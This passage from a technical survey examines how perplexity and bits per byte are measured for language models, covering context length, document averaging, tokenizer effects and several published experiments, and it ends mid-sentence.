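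Researchers still use different lengths, sometimes within one paper. *JARQ* (2026) uses separate pieces of 2,048 tokens, while *ParoQuant* (2025) uses 8,192 tokens for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models but 4,096 for Llama 2. Both papers are about quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. They compare each model before and after quantization at the same length, so the choice of length does little harm to that comparison. But the perplexities in *ParoQuant* are not a fair comparison of Llama 2 with Llama 3, because the models had different amounts of context.

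### The experiment in *Rethinking Perplexity*

In *Rethinking Perplexity*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much length affects the perplexity of five models on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. They first split 2,048-token inputs into windows. Perplexity fell by 57–62%, or 1.2 to 1.4 bits per token, as the window grew from 16 to 1,024 tokens. A large fall is expected because a 16-token window gives a model only 7.5 tokens of context on average.

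They then compared a fixed window of 1,024 tokens with a single pass over inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens:

| Model | Fixed window of 1,024 | Full input, 1,024 | Full input, 2,048 | Full input, 4,096 | Full input, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.97 | 13.81 | 12.94 | 12.08 | 11.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.71 | 15.73 | 14.65 | 13.89 | 12.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.05 | 13.07 | 12.23 | 11.22 | 10.31 |
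| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.12 | 10.17 | 9.55 | 8.83 | 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.09 | 10.06 | 9.44 | 8.71 | 8.05 |

For Qwen2.5 32B, perplexity over the full input falls from 10.06 to 8.05 as inputs get longer, while the fixed-window score stays at 10.09. Every column of the table ranks the five models in the same order, but comparing scores from different columns can make a weaker model seem better. The 14-billion-parameter model scores 8.16 on inputs of 8,192 tokens, for example, while the 32-billion-parameter model scores 8.71 on inputs of 4,096. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that fixed windows particularly disadvantage larger models, but their table gives little support for this. At 8,192 tokens, the full-input score is lower than the fixed-window score by 21% for the smallest Qwen model, 19% for the middle one and 20% for the largest.

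Their fixed-window procedure differs from the usual method with overlapping windows. For a text of T tokens and a window of w, they calculate:

$$L=\frac{1}{T-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-w+1}\left(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})\right)$$

A window starts at every token, and the formula averages the loss over every token in each window, not only the new ones. The model presumably sees only the earlier tokens inside the window, because otherwise the window would not affect its predictions. A token far from both ends of the text therefore enters the average w times, once at each position in the window. Its average context is (w − 1)/2 tokens, the same as with separate pieces. The overlap multiplies the computation without adding context, so the criticism of fixed windows in *Rethinking Perplexity* applies to separate pieces and much less to strided scoring. Cheng and colleagues also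 cite lm-eval as an example of overlapping windows, but lm-eval does not use them.

The first two columns of the table should be identical for an input of 1,024 tokens, because it contains exactly one window of 1,024. They differ by 0.02 to 0.16, and the share of tokens the model guessed correctly differs by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points, so the two procedures must differ in some other way. The published fixed-window score is also the same to four decimal places at every input length, probably because Cheng and colleagues measured it once and repeated it.

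Llama 3.2 3B unexpectedly does worse than the 1B model from the same family. The 1B row looks right, so swapped labels probably aren't the cause. *LogbQuant* (2026) reports C4 perplexities of 13.87 for the 1B model and 11.25 for the 3B model. In a separate test of a quantized 1B model, Cheng and colleagues found that perplexity fell from 14.0 to 11.4 as the input grew, which also fits the 1B row. The 3B row doesn't fit, and Cheng and colleagues may have loaded the version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions. Such training usually raises perplexity on ordinary web text. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) gives that version a C4 perplexity of 13.49, which would explain much of the excess but perhaps not all.

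### A bias or a real benefit?

Cheng and colleagues treat the fall in perplexity with longer inputs as a bias in the measure. Testing whether context really helps requires scoring the same tokens with different amounts of text before them. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, did this with four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 books and 500 scientific documents. They took 32-token spans a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each document and near its end, then scored each span with increasing amounts of preceding text. Average loss fell with each of twelve doublings of the context, and each reduction was about four-fifths the size of the one before. The curves were nearly the same for all four positions.

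The benefit is therefore real, at least for books and scientific documents. Scheibner and colleagues found a similar decline on web pages from C4. For most of their models, they used only strings of at least 4,096 tokens, so that every string contributed to every context length.

The results of Lufkin and colleagues suggest that the gains should shrink as the input gets longer, but in *Rethinking Perplexity* the last doubling helped at least as much as the first in all five models. For Qwen2.5 32B, the three doublings of the input lowered the loss by 0.093, 0.115 and 0.114 bits per token. The text may have changed along with the length. Most C4 pages are much shorter than 8,192 tokens, so Cheng and colleagues must have either joined pages together or kept only the long ones, and they do not specify which. Long web pages may be easier to predict, and there is no way to separate this from the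 effect of context in their figures.

Extra context does help a model predict text, but it can make a comparison between two models misleading. Press and colleagues trained the same model design on pieces of different lengths and scored each version on Wikipedia articles at its own training length. When the articles were cut into separate pieces, the version trained on 3,072 tokens had a perplexity of 18.65 and the version trained on 1,024 had 19.11. When the window instead moved forward one token at a time (a stride of 1), the scores were 17.92 and 17.97. Almost all of the 3,072-token version's advantage had come from having fewer cuts in the test text. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) similarly concludes that its own method, ALiBi, which lets a model accept inputs longer than those it trained on, improved perplexity on longer inputs largely because fewer tokens had little context.

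The effect of window length also depends on the text, and a short window raises perplexity far more on code than on books. When Hutchins and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens, the longer window lowered the loss per token by 1% on books, 10% on mathematics papers and 17% on code.

### Averaging by token or by document

Suppose a test set has one document of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 2 bits per token and another of 99,000 tokens with a loss of 4 bits per token. Pooling all the tokens gives

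$$\frac{1{,}000\times 2+99{,}000\times 4}{100{,}000}=3.98$$

bits per token, a perplexity of 15.8. Averaging the two documents' losses gives 3.0 bits, a perplexity of 8. The pooled figure describes the cost of compressing the whole collection, and the long document almost completely determines it. The average by document describes how well the model predicts a document picked at random, but each token in the short document counts 99 times as much as one in the long document.

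*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) scores only key tokens, which depend on distant text, and pools them across 10,000 government reports. Each report has between 6 and 7,127 key tokens. Averaging by document instead could give six tokens in one report as much influence as several thousand in another.

Short documents also give unstable scores. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) finds that perplexity varies widely among well-written Wikipedia sentences shorter than 25 tokens, and that it tends to fall as the text gets longer. A likely reason is that most of a short text consists of early tokens, which the model must predict from little context. Averaging by document gives these noisy scores the same weight as scores from long documents. Pooling tokens across documents reduces their influence but can hide a model's failure on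 a common kind of short document.

### Packing and document boundaries

During training, developers usually pack documents together to fill inputs of a fixed length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that joins documents end to end, marks the end of each one with a special token, and cuts the result into sequences of 16,000 tokens. A mask prevents the model from using tokens from other documents in the same sequence. The position count restarts at each new document, and the loss leaves out each document's first token because the model would have to predict it without any context.

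Evaluators have to make the same decisions about a test set. If the loss is 10 bits on the first token of a document and 3 bits on every other token, counting the first token raises the average from 3 to 3.014 bits in a document of 500 tokens, but to 3.35 bits in a message of 20. If the test set is packed without a mask, the model also predicts the start of each document with unrelated text as context. Hugging Face's example does this by joining all the WikiText-2 articles into one long text and moving the window across their boundaries.

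*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) scores each held-out document separately, so that other documents can't affect the result. Models trained with the mask had the lowest perplexity, which suggests that unrelated text interferes with training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reproduces this result but finds that training without the mask works better for related documents, such as groups of news articles, at least when the model is trained on the same data more than once. Joining related documents, such as the files of a code repository, can therefore be useful.

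### Loss by position

A single average doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the first few tokens, but a plot of the average loss at each position in the document can. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages the loss at each position over a test set of 10,000 long web documents, all cut to the same length. It groups the positions into ranges that double in size, such as 513 to 1,024 and 1,025 to 2,048, because loss changes quickly at first and slowly later.

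Cutting every document to the same length is essential. If half the documents were news items of 1,000 tokens and half were manuals of 10,000, every token after position 1,000 would come from a manual. If manuals were easier to predict, the curve would drop there even for a model that made no use of the extra context. The plot can also mislead when the documents have equal lengths, because the end of a document differs from its beginning. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) finds that key tokens become more common towards the end of long documents, and attributes this to both the structure of the documents and the growing amount of text before each token.

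*Giraffe* (2023) reduces the problem by scoring only the last 256 tokens of each N-token window, so the average excludes early tokens predicted from little context. Lufkin and colleagues go further by keeping the scored span the same while the context grows. They also found that the final spans of the scientific documents were slightly harder to predict than the others when the model saw only a little preceding text. Reference lists and appendices may be the cause. The difference disappeared once the model had a few thousand bytes of context.

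## Books, web pages, mathematics papers, code and proofs in one experiment

PG-19 contains only old books, but developers also want to know how well a model predicts code, web pages and technical papers. In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) trained one model design on five kinds of text and compared the perplexities. The best scores range from 1.80 on code to 13.64 on web pages. These scores support some narrow conclusions, but they can't be used to rank the five kinds of text by difficulty. Most of the models have about 200 million parameters, so their absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest.

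### A memory for earlier tokens

Each layer of a Transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages the corresponding values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A model normally discards the keys and values of text that has left its context, but Wu and colleagues kept them. Their 12-layer model processes each document in order, one segment at a time. After each segment, the ninth layer adds its keys and values to an external memory. For each new token, this layer looks up the 32 closest keys in the memory and also uses the nearby text. During training, the model learns how much weight to give to what it retrieves.

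The search is approximate and finds about 90% of the true closest matches. Training does not update the stored entries, which keeps a large memory practical. A memory of 8,192 tokens raised the time per training step from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, and one of about 65,000 tokens raised it to 0.6 seconds. The memory starts empty for each document, so it holds only earlier text from the same document.

Some versions of the model also have the cache from Transformer-XL, which gives every layer access to the segment just before the current one.

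### How the five corpora differ

The mathematics papers come from the preprint server arXiv. Wu and colleagues used the papers' LaTeX source, the typesetting code mathematicians write in, so the model has to predict commands, brackets and citation labels as well as prose.

The code comes from open-source repositories on GitHub, in C, C++, Java, Python, Go and TypeScript. Individual files are often short and depend on other files, so Wu and colleagues joined all the files in each repository into one document. They put the files in random order but kept each subdirectory together. The longest repository has just over 9 million tokens.

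The proofs are for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Of the 684 theories in the corpus, each a set of files on one topic, 627 come from the public Archive of Formal Proofs and 57 from Isabelle's standard library. Files come after the ones they import, so a theorem appears before the files that rely on it. In a repository with its files in random order, a function's definition may come after the code that calls it, so a memory of earlier text does not yet contain it. Part of the difference between the code and proof scores may therefore come from how Wu and colleagues assembled the documents.

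The web pages come from C4, excluding those with fewer than 4,096 tokens because a long memory cannot help on a short page. The books come from PG-19.

Wu and colleagues trained separate models from scratch on each corpus. A score on proofs therefore comes from a model trained only on proofs, and the table does not show how one general model would do on all five kinds of text. They trained for 500,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens each, except on the small Isabelle corpus, where they stopped after 100,000 steps because the models began to overfit.

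### Which comparisons are sound

The next table gives the per-token perplexities of the simplest and most elaborate models in the experiment. The simplest processes segments of 512 tokens and has no memory or cache. The most elaborate processes segments of 2,048 tokens and has a cache of the same length and a memory of about 65,000 tokens.

| Corpus | Simplest model | Most elaborate model | Bits saved per token | Reduction in loss |
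|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 3.29 | 2.26 | 0.54 | 32% |
| Books | 13.71 | 11.37 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Web pages | 17.20 | 13.64 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Code | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Proofs | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.63 | 39% |

The number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities. For papers, the ratio is 3.29 divided by 2.26, or 1.456, which gives a saving of 0.54 bits. Perplexity fell most on web pages, by 3.56 points, and by only 1.25 points on code. The order is reversed in bits, because a one-point drop saves far more bits at a perplexity of 3 than at 17.

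Within each row, both models use the same tokenizer on the same kind of text, so neither explains the improvement. The improvement is also much larger than chance variation. When Wu and colleagues trained two of their models three times each with different random seeds, each model's perplexity (2.67 for one, 2.37 for the other) varied by only about 0.01 between runs.

The two models also differ in segment length and cache, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory. The next table uses other results from the experiment to compare models that differ only in whether they have a memory. It gives the bits saved per token when Wu and colleagues added a memory to the simplest model and to a model that already had segments of 2,048 tokens and a cache.

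| Corpus | 8,192 tokens of memory, simplest model | 8,192 tokens of memory, long segments and cache | 65,000 tokens of memory, long segments and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Books | 0.16 | less than 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Web pages | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Code | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Proofs | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The same memory of 8,192 tokens lowers perplexity far more when added to the simplest model. That model predicts the start of every segment with little or no context. A longer segment, a cache or a memory would each reduce this problem, so whichever is added first produces most of the improvement. Wu and colleagues call the gain from adding 8,192 tokens of memory to the stronger model substantial, which is accurate for code and proofs. On books, perplexity fell only from 11.88 to 11.84, or about 0.005 bits per token, which is within the variation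 between random seeds that Hutchins and colleagues saw on PG-19.

The larger memory helped the stronger model on every corpus, most of all on code. But with 512-token segments and a cache, enlarging the memory from 8,192 to 65,000 tokens left perplexity on web pages unchanged at 14.04. Many of these pages may be too short to fill the larger memory.

The best-known claim in *Memorizing Transformers* is that a model with a memory of 8,192 tokens can match a conventional Transformer with five times as many parameters. Wu and colleagues tested this only on mathematics papers, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their conventional models had segments of 2,048 tokens but no cache. Among the smaller models, adding a cache alone to such a model lowered perplexity on papers from 2.69 to 2.42, and then adding the memory lowered it to 2.33. The cache alone gave about three-quarters of the total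 reduction in bits, so a conventional model with a cache would have been much harder to match. The result is also weak evidence about books, where the same memory hardly helped a model that already had a cache.

Bits saved per token are a poor way to compare the corpora, since a token of code may cover less text than a token of a novel. The percentage reduction in loss avoids this problem, because converting the losses in one row to bits per byte multiplies both by the same number of tokens per byte and leaves the percentage unchanged. By this measure, the extra context and memory helped most on code, then on proofs and papers, and least on web pages and books.

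Even this comparison favours text with short tokens. If a token covers four bytes in a novel and two in a paper, a segment of 512 tokens has about 2,000 bytes of the novel but only about 1,000 of the paper. The simplest model therefore has less text to predict from on papers, so extra context can help more.

Hutchins and colleagues propose another reason why papers benefit more than books. LaTeX source is full of theorems, jargon and citations, which a model can predict by looking up one particular earlier passage. In a novel, working out which character "her" refers to may require combining several weak clues over several layers. As evidence, they compare a 13-layer model with a window of 512 tokens and a 12-layer model with a window of 2,048. On papers, the model with the longer window did better, scoring 1.31 bits per token against 1.42. They report that the 13-layer model did better on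 books, but the two tied, with both scoring 3.58 bits per token and versions that predict single bytes scoring 0.989 and 0.990. The experiment therefore supports their explanation for papers but not the one for novels.

### Why papers score 2.26 and books 11.37

The most elaborate model has a perplexity about five times as high on books as on mathematics papers. Part of this gap comes from the tokenizer, so it doesn't show that mathematics is easier to predict than fiction. Wu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which covers common English words well but splits the special characters of LaTeX into small pieces. A paper in their corpus has roughly as many tokens as a book. Hutchins and colleagues used the same corpus and give the same reason for their low scores on papers, where many tokens are a single character.

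LaTeX also contains many tokens that are almost certain. Suppose a tokenizer splits `\frac{a}{b}`, the code for the fraction a/b, into eight tokens: the backslash, "frac", the two letters and four braces. Once "frac" has appeared, a model that has learned the syntax can easily predict the braces. If each brace contributes 0.05 bits and each of the other four tokens contributes 2 bits, the total is 8.2 bits, or 1.025 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 2.03. Without the braces, the perplexity would be 4. Including the braces roughly halves the perplexity, even though the model predicts the mathematical content no better.

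Bits per byte (BPB) corrects for token length. Wu and colleagues do not report how many bytes their tokens cover, so the token lengths below are illustrative assumptions. Four bytes is a reasonable guess for books, because the results of Hutchins and colleagues on PG-19 imply about 5.9 bytes per word and 1.5 tokens per word with similar vocabularies. The table includes three possible values for papers.

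| Text | Bits per token | Assumed bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 3.51 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| Papers | 1.18 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Papers | 1.18 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| Papers | 1.18 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

Books have five times the perplexity of papers and three times the loss per token, but if papers average two bytes per token, books have only 1.5 times the loss per byte. The losses per byte would be equal if LaTeX averaged 1.34 bytes per token, which seems too short for text that also contains a lot of ordinary English. LaTeX source is therefore probably easier to predict than fiction even per byte. But a byte of LaTeX may belong to a closing brace, a command or a label already used ten times, which are easy to predict even for a model that could not supply the next step of a proof.

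Later papers on the same corpora make the comparison across columns even harder. Hutchins and colleagues used the T5 vocabulary for books and the vocabulary of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, for papers and code. They also used the test set for books and papers but the validation set for code, and trained their code models on about twice as many tokens. Fathi, Pilault and colleagues (2023) kept these vocabularies and splits in *Block-State Transformers* so that they could compare their models with the earlier ones. That was the right choice for comparisons within a column, but their table reports plain perplexities. A reader who compares 10.42 for books with 2.41 for papers and 1.83 for code is therefore also comparing different tokenizers and kinds of split.

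### One mathematics paper, token by token

An average also hides which tokens improved. Wu and colleagues picked one mathematics paper of 22,000 tokens at random and scored it twice with the same model, first with a memory of 8,192 tokens and then with one of about 32,000. For each token they calculated

$$\Delta_i=\text{loss}_{8\text{K}}(x_i)-\text{loss}_{32\text{K}}(x_i)$$

so a positive value means that the larger memory helped. For the first 8,192 tokens the difference is zero, because both memories hold the same text. After that, the larger memory helps on average, but a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the gain. Some predictions get worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that with more entries to choose from, a useful one may drop out of the 32 closest matches.

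The paper does not report what share of tokens improved, but a small share could account for the gain. If the loss falls by 5 bits on 2% of tokens and stays the same on the rest, the average loss falls by 0.1 bits per token. That would lower perplexity from 2.42 to 2.26, which is the full gain on mathematics papers from adding a memory of 65,000 tokens to the stronger model.

Wu and colleagues then looked at what the model had retrieved for the tokens that improved most. In mathematics papers these were often citations and references. In one case the model had to complete the citation label "ComtetMonthusYor" at token 20,389, and it retrieved a use of the label from about 18,000 tokens earlier. In another, the author had named an equation "asdfg", apparently by typing adjacent keys. Knowing mathematics or English would not help a model predict that name, but a model that can find the earlier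 label can copy it. As far as the retrieved passages show, both labels had last appeared more than 8,192 tokens earlier, beyond the reach of the smaller memory.

For code, the model looked up function and variable names, and for Isabelle, it often found the statement of the lemma it was about to name. A model can get better at these lookups, which are useful, without getting better at mathematics, and perplexity does not distinguish between the two improvements. The study was qualitative and used a slightly older version of the model, and its detailed plot covers only one paper, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large the effect is.

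### Scores for many kinds of text

Wu and colleagues compared five corpora. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended this comparison to 546 domains from 16 sources, including 100 programming languages, 100 Reddit forums and many academic fields. To make comparisons fair, developers using the benchmark should remove any training document that shares a paragraph with the test text, keep the training data in a fixed order, use the same vocabulary and score each document in the same way. If the vocabularies have to differ, the benchmark uses bits per byte (BPB). Most domains have about 100,000 tokens in each split, so that scores for rare programming languages are as reliable as those for popular ones.

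Unlike Wu and colleagues, Magnusson and colleagues scored the same models on every domain. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters each, using about 150 billion tokens from a different collection for each model. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on the arXiv papers in RedPajama, yet Magnusson and colleagues report that the same model can score 14 on peS2o, another collection of academic papers. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score only about 50,000, so the C4 model did worse than uniform guessing on the arXiv papers because it gave very low probabilities to the tokens that actually appeared. The two collections overlap in subject, but their papers were processed differently, and the arXiv version contains a lot of LaTeX. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that the filters used to clean web text had removed this kind of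 writing from the training data altogether. The models that Wu and colleagues tested on papers had been trained on LaTeX, and papers had the third-lowest perplexity of the five corpora, above code and proofs but far below books.

One score like this can dominate an average. RedPajama has seven domains in the benchmark, and Magnusson and colleagues average their perplexities so that every domain counts equally. If the other six domains all had a perplexity of 14, the average would be about 55,900. Averaging the losses first and then taking the exponential would give about 60. Neither average shows that the model does well on six domains and fails on one, which is a good reason to publish the separate scores.

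The separate scores also show changes that would be hidden in an average. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains, although it improved on most. Other differences come from the format of the text. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long threads from the forum 4chan had lower ones, probably because the threads gave the models more context.

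Magnusson and colleagues also added up the loss for each vocabulary entry. For a Pythia model with 7 billion parameters, 5% of the entries made up about half of the total loss on a set of web domains. These entries are common strings, which are easy to predict on average but occur so often that their small losses add up. A model could therefore lower its perplexity considerably by predicting common words better, while getting no better at predicting the rare names that mattered in the mathematics paper.

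No single source gave perplexities that predicted how well the six models did on question-answering and reasoning tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, the rank correlation with perplexity was −0.77 for C4 and 0.94 for RedPajama. But such correlations are unstable with only six models. Even the models' rankings on the same task at neighbouring points in training had an average correlation of 0.51.

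Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, chose a single score that does not depend on token length. Their benchmark has 158,577 books, and they score models by byte-level perplexity, which they call normalised perplexity:

$$\text{normalised perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{\text{total loss}}{\text{bytes}}\right)=2^{\text{BPB}}$$

Stanić and colleagues' best Transformer had a normalised perplexity of 2.262 after the equivalent of 6 hours of training on one consumer graphics card and 2.032 after 96 hours, or 1.18 and 1.02 BPB. They say that the measure also allows comparisons between different problems, such as predicting natural language and predicting code. It puts the results in the same unit, but one problem may still be harder than the other. They also kept books on Java programming and statistics out of the training data to test the models on unfamiliar subjects. The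 96-hour models had lower normalised perplexity on these books than on the ordinary test books. Since the models had less chance to learn these subjects, a likely reason is that the books repeat code and use standard terminology.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the text on which token-level scores are most misleading. Stanić and colleagues removed books with fewer than 3.2 bytes per token because many of these were price guides, calorie tables or badly formatted mathematics. With a vocabulary built from English Wikipedia, token length in the books they set aside for special tests ranged from 2.52 bytes for French and French-learning books to 3.67 bytes for woodworking.

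Developers now often track a model's performance on a mixture of sources during training. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the small validation set used for the open model OLMo 3. Its 18,523 documents come from sources that include C4, The Pile, WikiText-103 and Dolma, which contains web pages, books, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues score the set in bits per byte (BPB) to compare models that predict bytes with models that predict longer tokens.

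A mixture covers more kinds of text than PG-19, but a model's score on it depends on the proportions. If half the bytes are prose and half are code, a model with 0.9 BPB on prose and 0.5 on code has the same overall score, 0.7, as one with 0.8 on prose and 0.6 on code. If prose made up three-quarters of the bytes, the first model would score 0.80 and the second 0.75.

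## Comparing models with different tokenizers: bits per byte and its limits

Byte-level models, such as those of Wang and colleagues, share no vocabulary with models that predict longer tokens. Researchers usually compare the two kinds in bits per byte (BPB), because the number of bytes depends only on the text. If two models assign the same probability to a text, they get the same BPB on it, however their tokenizers split it. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, uses BPB for this reason, and Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, calls it "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity". The denominator is independent of the tokenizer, but the total loss in the numerator still depends on it, even before training.

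The number of bytes is also the same only if the text is the same. Languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content, partly because most English letters take one byte and the letters of many other scripts take two or three. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025), a study of how tokenizers treat different languages, reports that Burmese needs 3.51 times as many bytes as English, and Shan 3.94 times as many. If a model needs the same total number of bits for an English passage and its Burmese translation, its BPB is about 3.5 times lower on the translation. A lower BPB in Burmese than in English therefore does not mean that the model knows Burmese better.

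BPB also does not correct for differences in how two models were trained. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) repaired a tokenizer that split Nepali words badly and trained the same small model with the old and new versions. BPB on held-out Nepali fell from 0.4080 to 0.3899. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but the repaired tokenizer's tokens were longer, so its model trained on about three times as much text. Separating the effect of the tokenizer from that of the extra text requires another run, in which the model with the old tokenizer trains on as much text as the model with the new one. The study's design included such a run.

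### Other ways to split the same string

Evaluators normally score only one tokenization of a text, the one the tokenizer produces by default. A vocabulary usually allows many others. With the tokens "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab", for example, the string "cab" can be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. The model gives some probability to each, so the probability of the string S is the sum over all tokenizations T that spell it:

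$$P(S)=\sum_{T\to S}P(T)$$

Counting only one tokenization of a text overstates the model's loss. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum of their probabilities from a sample. They draw tokenizations at random, divide the model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this for English and German models that they had trained on news. On English news, perplexity per word fell only from 22.62 to about 22.56. The reduction was larger on unfamiliar text, up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9% on German web pages. Even a 1.9% lower perplexity saves only 0.027 bits per word out of about 7.5. They also found that the model predicted a repeated word much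 worse when it was split differently the second time, so copying a word seems to depend on seeing the same tokens again.

Their method needed a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to its own splits. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, avoided this by drawing the splits from the language model. They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Summing over splits lowered the loss by less than 0.5% in most cases. The largest reductions were 2.0% on transcribed speeches and 1.6% on Twitter posts for GPT-2, and 1.3% on Basque for BLOOM. For nine in ten words on Wikipedia, the default split had over 99.9% of the estimated probability. The exceptions were mostly rare words, such as "temnospondyls".

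An error of this size is harmless when one model is 10% better than another, but differences between tokenizers can be much smaller. Meister trained the same network with many tokenizers and measured BPB on FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into 215 languages. The 24 tokenizers built with the two most common algorithms scored between 2.618 and 2.687, a range of 2.6%. If ignoring other tokenizations raised one tokenizer's BPB by 0.1% and another's by 2%, their order could change.

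### What a model scores before training

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, raise a more basic problem by asking what BPB a model has before training. An untrained network gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, at least under the common initialisation methods they analyse. In their example network of width 4,096, the deviation from uniform probabilities adds 0.0045 bits per token to a loss of 15 bits.

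With V tokens in the vocabulary, a uniform model gives each a probability of 1/V, so every token costs the base-2 logarithm of V. If the tokenizer cuts a text of B bytes into N tokens, then

$$\text{BPB}_{\text{untrained}}=\frac{N}{B}\times\log_2 V$$

If the vocabulary is the 256 possible byte values, N equals B and the result is 8 bits per byte. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the text needs fewer of them, but each token takes more bits, and the two effects do not cancel in general.

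Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the balance for byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most widely used way to build a vocabulary. BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. On English web text, untrained BPB is lowest at 24,114 tokens, where it is 3.24. From there to a vocabulary of about a million, the cost of a token rises by 37%, from 14.6 to 20 bits, but the average token covers only 13% more text. BPB therefore climbs to 3.93. Other texts have very different minima:

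| Text and tokenizer | Vocabulary with lowest untrained BPB | BPB there | BPB at largest vocabulary tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, BPE | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French, BPE | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Code, BPE | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Hindi, BPE | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian, BPE | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese, BPE | no minimum up to 1 million | – | 3.21 |
| English, SuperBPE | about 34 million | 2.04 | 2.04 |

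SuperBPE, in the last row, allows a token to span several words. The SuperBPE paper released two tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one that allows this and one that doesn't. On the same English text, their untrained scores differ by 0.88 BPB. Each token adds 17.6 bits in both cases, so the whole difference comes from SuperBPE using about 50 fewer tokens per thousand bytes.

These systems differ because their vocabularies came from real text. BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so even a uniform choice among tokens makes common text more likely than random bytes. A tokenizer that cut text into blocks of k bytes, regardless of the data, would have no such advantage. It would have 256 to the power k possible tokens, so a uniform choice would take 8k bits per token, and every untrained model would score exactly 8 bits per byte.

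Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that BPB is not tokenizer-agnostic, which is true in the sense that untrained models with different tokenizers get different BPB scores. These scores still measure compression correctly, because the untrained SuperBPE system would compress the English text into a smaller file. But it is misleading to attribute the whole BPB difference between two systems to what their networks have learned.

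### Does the advantage survive training?

The differences between untrained models are much larger than those between trained models, so it matters how much of them remains after training. Hutchins and colleagues' tokenizer experiment on PG-19 allows a rough check because it changed only the vocabulary. We can use the number of tokens per word to calculate what an untrained model with each vocabulary would have scored on the same books. The trained scores below are the experiment's word-level perplexities converted to BPB.

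| Vocabulary | BPB of a uniform model | BPB after training |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 8.00 | 0.960 |
| 512 | 3.95 | 0.932 |
| 8,000 | 3.63 | 0.920 |
| 32,000 | 3.71 | 0.903 |
| 128,000 | 3.95 | 0.894 |

The byte vocabulary's BPB is 4.05 higher than that of the 128,000-token vocabulary before training, but only 0.07 higher afterward. The ranking also changes, with the 8,000-token vocabulary going from the lowest BPB of the five to the third-lowest. A likely explanation is that the information built into the tokenizer, mainly the spelling of common words, is among the first things a network learns from the data. The remaining 0.07 may not come from the initial gap, because longer tokens also gave the other models more text to learn from and more context for their predictions.

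The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their byte-level models start at 8 BPB, while the comparison models, which have vocabularies of 49,152 tokens, probably start at less than half that. After training, the byte-level models have lower BPB than comparison models with the same number of parameters, but higher BPB than those trained with the same amount of computation. Running the comparison models' layers four times closes most of the gap at equal size, so computation per byte seems to matter more than the starting point. However, the byte-level models also benefited from two special training techniques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

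Together, these results make it unlikely that a large initial advantage determines the ranking of well-trained models. They cannot rule out a remaining effect of 1% or 2%, and many tokenizers in current studies differ by only that much.

### Subtracting a baseline

One might try to remove the tokenizer's contribution by comparing each model with a simple baseline that uses the same tokens. Roh and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to predict the best vocabulary size for a model. Their baseline is a unigram model, which gives every token its overall frequency u in the text and ignores context. The unigram-normalised loss is the average improvement over this baseline, with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

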